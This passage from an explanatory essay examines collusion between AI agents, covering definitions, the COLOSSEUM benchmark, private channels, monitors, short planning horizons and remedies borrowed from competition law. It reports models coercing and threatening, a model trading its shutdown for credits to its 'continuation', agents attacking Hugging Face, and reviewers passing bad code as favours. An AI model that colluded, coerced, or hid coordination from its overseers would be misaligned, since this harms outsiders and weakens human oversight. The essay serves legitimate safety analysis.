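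By 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation was putting more emphasis on risk. In June, it announced a research fund of up to $10 million with Google DeepMind and other partners. The Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) describes the fund's aim as understanding, evaluating and controlling the risks from large numbers of interacting agents. According to the Foundation's *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap* (2026), its research director, Lewis Hammond, told students in August to consider dual-use risks when choosing projects and named detecting and preventing collusion as a promising area.

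Some researchers now include good outcomes in the definition of cooperativeness. *Math for AI safety* (2026) calls an AI cooperative to the extent that its interactions with people and other AIs produce broadly good outcomes for humanity. Dafoe and colleagues had defined the field more narrowly, as helping a given set of individuals improve their joint welfare. Under the newer definition, two expert price-fixers are not cooperative, and the claim that cooperativeness is beneficial is almost a truism. But the definition doesn't help a developer decide whether to teach an agent to make credible commitments.

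*Cooperative AI* agrees that the skills are dangerous but argues that they are developing anyway, outside cooperative AI, so the field should study them and steer them toward beneficial uses. This argument is convincing for general abilities such as understanding others, which any developer of a useful assistant will want, but less so for specialized tools, such as devices that let agents make binding commitments, because those might arrive much later if nobody worked on them.

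### A short horizon does not remove the skill

An agent may be able to do something but have no tendency to do it. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Tilli lists properties that help predict how agents will treat each other. She groups the discount factor with altruism and spite as basic motives, and puts understanding others, making credible promises and coercing people under other headings. Making an agent short-sighted therefore removes one reason to cooperate but leaves it just as good at understanding others, making promises and issuing threats.

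Skill and willingness are easy to confuse in experiments. In *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), AI agents tried to influence other agents through persuasion, deception or coercion. Coercion had the smallest and least consistent effect overall. On one measure, this was largely because Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to coerce in 95% of its attempts, so the small effect doesn't necessarily mean that current models are bad at coercion. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 made threats nearly every time. In 64% to 91% of cases, depending on the model, they also used a tool that raised the risk of harm to a named person.

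Willingness to cooperate can also have several sources. In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) tried to separate them in a simulated economy. Each model earned credits by doing tasks, paid 10 credits per round to keep running, and faced shutdown if its balance fell below zero. It then chose between options that paid different amounts to itself and to another model. In some versions, they told the model in its prompt that future partners would see its choices, so generosity could earn it a good reputation.

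OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model GLM 5.3 became more generous when their choices were public, especially toward models unlike themselves. Publicity made little difference to Claude Fable 5.1, which was already generous to nearly everyone. A shorter horizon would probably weaken the first two models' concern for reputation but have little effect on Claude's generosity. GPT-5.6 Sol also had a motive unrelated to reputation. It was often willing to be shut down in exchange for 10,000 extra credits for a copy that the prompt called its "continuation", but almost never when the prompt called the same copy a "fork".

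Perrault and Wilder warn that current models' behavior in such tests changes easily with the wording, so these results may not hold in other settings. They are similarly cautious about the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents risked their own success for the group. i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) described this behavior as self-sacrifice. The agents may have cared about the group for its own sake or expected its success to serve their own goals, and Perrault and Wilder think the public evidence can't easily settle which.

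A skilled agent may even become more dangerous when it stops caring about the future. A threat can bring gains immediately, while honest trade brings them slowly, as in Salib and Goldstein's model, so a short-sighted agent has more reason to make the threat. But patience can make threats worse, because only an agent that cares about later rounds would accept a loss to carry out a threat so that others believe its next one. Which effect is larger depends on whether the agent gains more from a single threat or from a reputation for carrying threats out.

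Binding commitments can also replace patience. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, two agents could sign an agreement that forces each to cooperate if the other has signed. Each then gets 3 instead of 1 in that round, so both would sign even at a δ of 0. Two price-fixers could do the same. As agents get better at making commitments and predicting each other, more collusion could happen without patience, which would lower q, the share of harm that short horizons can prevent. Someone who thinks cooperative skill is dangerous might therefore reject short horizons and try to limit what agents can commit to. Someone who thinks the skill is mostly beneficial could still want short-sighted agents for a few jobs, such as checking other agents' work, where a lasting relationship between the agents has little value to people.

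## Can collusion be prevented without giving up cooperation?

Most people between the two views want to prevent only harmful cooperation between agents, which requires someone to distinguish it from the rest. An instruction not to collude worked well in Keppo and colleagues' pricing experiment, but it is fairly obvious what collusion means for two rival sellers. An agent that shares work with twenty others may not know which of its arrangements the instruction covers.

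### Who gains, who loses, and compared with what?

People usually associate collusion with a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and a benefit to the colluders at someone else's expense. Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues (2023), in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, keep only the last of these. They drop secrecy because the harm is the same without it, and intention because they don't want to assume that artificial systems have intentions. In their definition, one way of playing a game is *weakly collusive* relative to another if two or more colluders all do better and all the victims do worse. It is *strongly collusive* if both ways of playing are also equilibria.

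This definition distinguishes the treaty from the cartel, which the patience threshold could not do. Under it, price-fixing is collusive because it helps both sellers but hurts the customer, while shared maintenance is not collusive because it also helps the outsider.

Whether cooperation counts as collusion depends on what it is compared with. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* gives the example of an AI that tries to hack a data center. A monitoring system reports it to a person, who shuts the AI down. If collusion means cooperating to gain at another's expense, the monitor and the person colluded against the AI. The essay concludes that collusion has no neutral definition.

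Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, object that the definition requires knowing what each agent values, even though it isn't clear that language models have consistent values. They also point out that the attack on Hugging Face left none of the agents worse off. Under their own definition, a group colludes if its members communicate and then all take actions that the operator or another outside party considers harmful. Communication can include watching each other's past actions. Ideally they would also require that the communication caused the actions, but checking this means rerunning events without the messages, which is often impossible.

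Others would keep secrecy as the test. *When Autonomy Goes Rogue* (2025) defines collusion as secret coordination that departs from the rules the system's designer intended. That definition would miss two of the clearest cases so far. The agents that attacked Hugging Face rarely tried to hide from people, and the pricing agents had no secret agreement. Secrecy may still be a useful warning sign while people are more powerful than AI systems, because agents planning something that people would stop have a reason to hide it.

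### Measuring the fall in a team's score

In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) give a team of agents one explicit objective and measure how far a subgroup pulls the team away from it. The agents divide up software jobs, schedule meetings, or move patients and supplies between hospitals. A group of two or more agents is *Δ-collusive* if its choices lower the team's score by at least Δ compared with a reference run without collusion.

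Suppose four agents each earn 10 for the team in the reference run, for a total of 40. Here are three other runs:

| What two of the agents do | Their rewards | The other two agents' rewards | Fall in team score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reserve the easy jobs for themselves | 11, 11 | 6, 7 | 5 |
| Shift credit from the others to themselves | 12, 12 | 8, 8 | 0 |
| Choose the same job by mistake | 7, 8 | 10, 10 | 5 |

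The measure detects the first pair's collusion but misses the second's and counts the third pair's mistake as collusion. Nakamura and colleagues therefore also calculate a *coalition advantage*, which is the average regret of the agents outside the group minus the average regret of those in it. An agent's regret is how much more it could have earned by changing only its own choice. If the pair that reserved the easy jobs could not have earned more, while the other two agents could have earned 3 and 1 more, the average regrets are 0 and 2, so the advantage is 2.

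The second row has a parallel in their hospital experiments. Groups that included the agent in charge of supplies usually gained an advantage while the hospitals' overall results stayed close to normal.

In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel without suggesting that they collude. In another version, they also told the two agents to maximize their own joint reward. A language model rated the conversations for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5.

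| Change from runs without a private channel | Private channel only | Told to maximize the pair's reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models whose pairs gained an advantage | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose conversations scored at least 1 point higher | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

The unprompted result is weaker than it looks, since 11 of 19 is close to what coin tosses would give. On average, the private channel raised the conversation score by 0.51 points, with a confidence interval from 0.35 to 0.71. The average change in advantage was 0.31, with an interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the true change could easily be zero. One model, GPT-4.1 mini, gained a significant advantage over 50 runs, but Nakamura and colleagues chose it for the longer test because its first results were high.

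Even the suspicious conversations may have been mostly harmless. In the study's example of unprompted collusion, one agent tells another which job it is taking and suggests that they avoid duplicating work, which most managers would call good teamwork. The study also can't fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having another channel.

The prompted result is more convincing, although agents that planned to collude often didn't follow through. An AI monitor that read the private channel and reported what it found to the whole team cut the prompted pairs' average advantage from 3.8 to 0.4, without changing the agents' horizons. But the monitor was instructed to flag any private arrangement about who would take which job, whether or not it affected anyone else, so it would have flagged harmless teamwork too.

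The largest gap is harm to outsiders, which a team's score counts only if its designer includes it. If the two price-fixing sellers are the team and profit is the objective, colluding raises their score from 2 to 6. If the objective also subtracts the customer's loss of 5, colluding lowers the score from 2 to 1. Someone auditing the Hugging Face agents would likewise have had to include harm to the company in the objective before the attack.

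### Learning programs that cannot wait for a reward

In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, Nisan and Zerah (June 2026) avoid the problem of detection by identifying programs that can't sustain collusion. They study programs that learn prices from experience, and they call a price dominated if some other price would have earned more in almost every round so far. A *domination-avoiding* program almost never charges a dominated price. Nisan and Zerah prove that when two of these programs compete in a standard market with equal costs, their long-run prices are within two price steps of the competitive price almost all of the time.

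The proof works by repeated elimination. In Keppo and colleagues' two-seller market, suppose neither seller can charge more than $2.00. The best reply to $2.00 is about $1.69, and the best reply to any lower price is lower still. Charging $1.69 therefore always earns more than charging anything higher, so both programs learn to drop the higher prices. The highest price either faces is now $1.69, and the best reply to that is $1.57. The next limits are $1.51, $1.49 and $1.48, approaching the competitive price of $1.47. The programs drop prices that are too low in the same way, starting from the lowest.

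Many standard learning methods are domination-avoiding, even when they store a limited number of past prices. Memory therefore doesn't explain why Q-learning programs collude. Nisan and Zerah attribute the collusion to foresight, the ability to accept a smaller reward now for a larger expected reward later. They compare this to the marshmallow test, in which a child who waits gets a larger treat, and say that domination-avoiding programs can't pass it.

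The guarantee holds only if both sellers use such programs, so a patient rival could still lead prices upward. The programs must also do more than earn as much on average as any single fixed price would have earned. Nisan and Zerah prove that programs meeting only that standard can keep prices arbitrarily high when customers have to buy from one of the two sellers. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) finds that a wide range of learning methods can reach collusive outcomes in repeated games where players remember part of the past. The difference seems to be that a program learning a whole strategy for the repeated game can learn to reward and punish, while one that judges each price by its immediate profit can't.

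The elimination theorem applies to any game with a finite number of choices, including the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating in that game earns less than defecting in every round, so domination-avoiding agents would almost always defect. They would abandon the maintenance treaty as reliably as they would abandon the cartel. Nisan and Zerah note that spontaneous cooperation is highly desirable in areas such as autonomous navigation and network routing, and they leave open how to design programs that cooperate only where it helps. Their result therefore offers a dependable way to stop one kind of collusion, but the same method would also prevent useful cooperation, which is the cooperative-AI view's longstanding objection.

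### Short horizons for some jobs only

A program that only sets prices loses little by being short-sighted, because it has few useful bargains to give up, and the same is true of a system that checks other agents' work. An assistant that deals with the same customer for months has much more to lose. A developer could therefore give short horizons to agents that review or compete with each other and longer ones to agents that maintain relationships with people.

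*Mitigating collusive self-preference by redaction and paraphrasing* offers a definition that suits this approach, in which an agent colludes if interacting with other agents causes it to fail in its assigned role. Under this definition, a reviewer that passes bad code as a favor has colluded, whether or not anyone can identify who was harmed. But the definition does not cover an agent that fixes prices because its owner told it to maximize the joint profit of two rivals, since that agent is performing its assigned role.

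A harder problem is that one model often fills both kinds of role. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* argues that developers who train agents to coordinate on large coding projects will find it hard to stop them from using the same skills and habits where they are unwelcome, because the settings are so similar. One reader replied that stopping a model from doing virology research was much easier than aligning it fully. That is a fair point about training in general, but a virology question is recognizable from its subject, while a request to approve a colleague's code looks the same whether or not a favor is involved. The attack on Hugging Face may be an example of coordination habits spreading to a setting where they were unwelcome.

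Separate models would help if training made the reviewer short-sighted. An easier option is to shorten the agents' relationship without changing their preferences. Suppose two agents with a δ of 0.95 can trade favors, with the payoffs of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If they meet every round, an agent that breaks the bargain gains 1 now but loses 2 in every later round, a total loss of 38 after discounting. If each agent meets one of 50 partners at random, the loss falls to 38/50, or 0.76, which is less than the gain of 1, so the bargain fails. At a δ of 0.99, preventing the bargain would take about 200 partners.

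*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) points out that regulators rotate staff to stop them from growing too close to an industry. Rotating AI reviewers in the same way lets the same model be patient with a customer and effectively short-sighted as a reviewer. However, rotation works only if the agents can't warn each other about who broke a bargain, and it doesn't stop copies of a model from cooperating because they expect each other to reason alike.

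Idowu and colleagues also suggest limiting an agent's planning horizon as a penalty after it has colluded, along with cutting off its communication channels or shared memory. Well-behaved agents would keep their long horizons. But the threat of losing a long horizon would deter only agents patient enough to care about keeping it.

### Cartels and joint ventures

Competition law already permits some cooperation between rivals and forbids the rest. In the United States, an agreement between competitors simply to fix prices is illegal whatever its effects. Courts are more lenient with genuine joint ventures, asking whether the restrictions serve a useful common project and whether the benefits outweigh the harm to competition. In 2006, the Supreme Court held that a joint venture between Texaco and Shell did not automatically break the law by charging one price for both companies' brands of gasoline.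 European law similarly exempts agreements that improve production or distribution if consumers get a fair share of the benefit and the restrictions are indispensable.

These questions about effects also apply fairly well to AI agents. Two agents that agree on who may write to a shared database need that restriction to keep the database in order, which benefits its users. Two pricing agents that agree not to undercut each other have no common project that needs the restriction. The answers are less clear when AI companies agree to slow down training. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* points out that such an agreement has the same structure as one between ordinary firms to save on research, so telling them apart requires a judgment about how dangerous AI is.

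The legal requirement to prove an agreement is hard to apply to AI agents. Ghaemi, in *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets*, argues that the law depends on showing intent and agreement between people, while agents may arrive at high prices simply by pursuing profit. An agent's written reasoning might provide some evidence, but it may not reveal why the agent acted as it did. Holding firms responsible for their agents' actions, regardless of intent, would remove the need to prove intent or agreement, but it could also punish firms for high prices that have innocent causes.

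Changing the market can make collusion harder without requiring proof of intent. Idowu and colleagues describe a case in which the European Commission made container shipping companies stop announcing planned price increases because the announcements could have helped them coordinate. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, hiding one seller's prices from the other also made collusion harder, even though both sellers stayed patient.

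Leniency programs also don't require agents to be less patient. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel to the European Commission. For agents, Idowu and colleagues propose immunity, and possibly a reward, for the first one to report. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent with a δ of 0.95 expects a payoff of 60 from keeping a cartel going and 19 from the rounds after it collapses. A reward of more than 41, or about 14 rounds of cartel profit, would make reporting the better choice. The maintenance treaty would survive because nobody would reward agents for reporting it.

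A reward that large would also tempt agents to start cartels so they could report them, or to report harmless cooperation. Developers can evade penalties by making a small change to a banned model and releasing it under a new name. Idowu and colleagues warn that harsh penalties could make agents avoid legitimate cooperation if the rules don't clearly define collusion.
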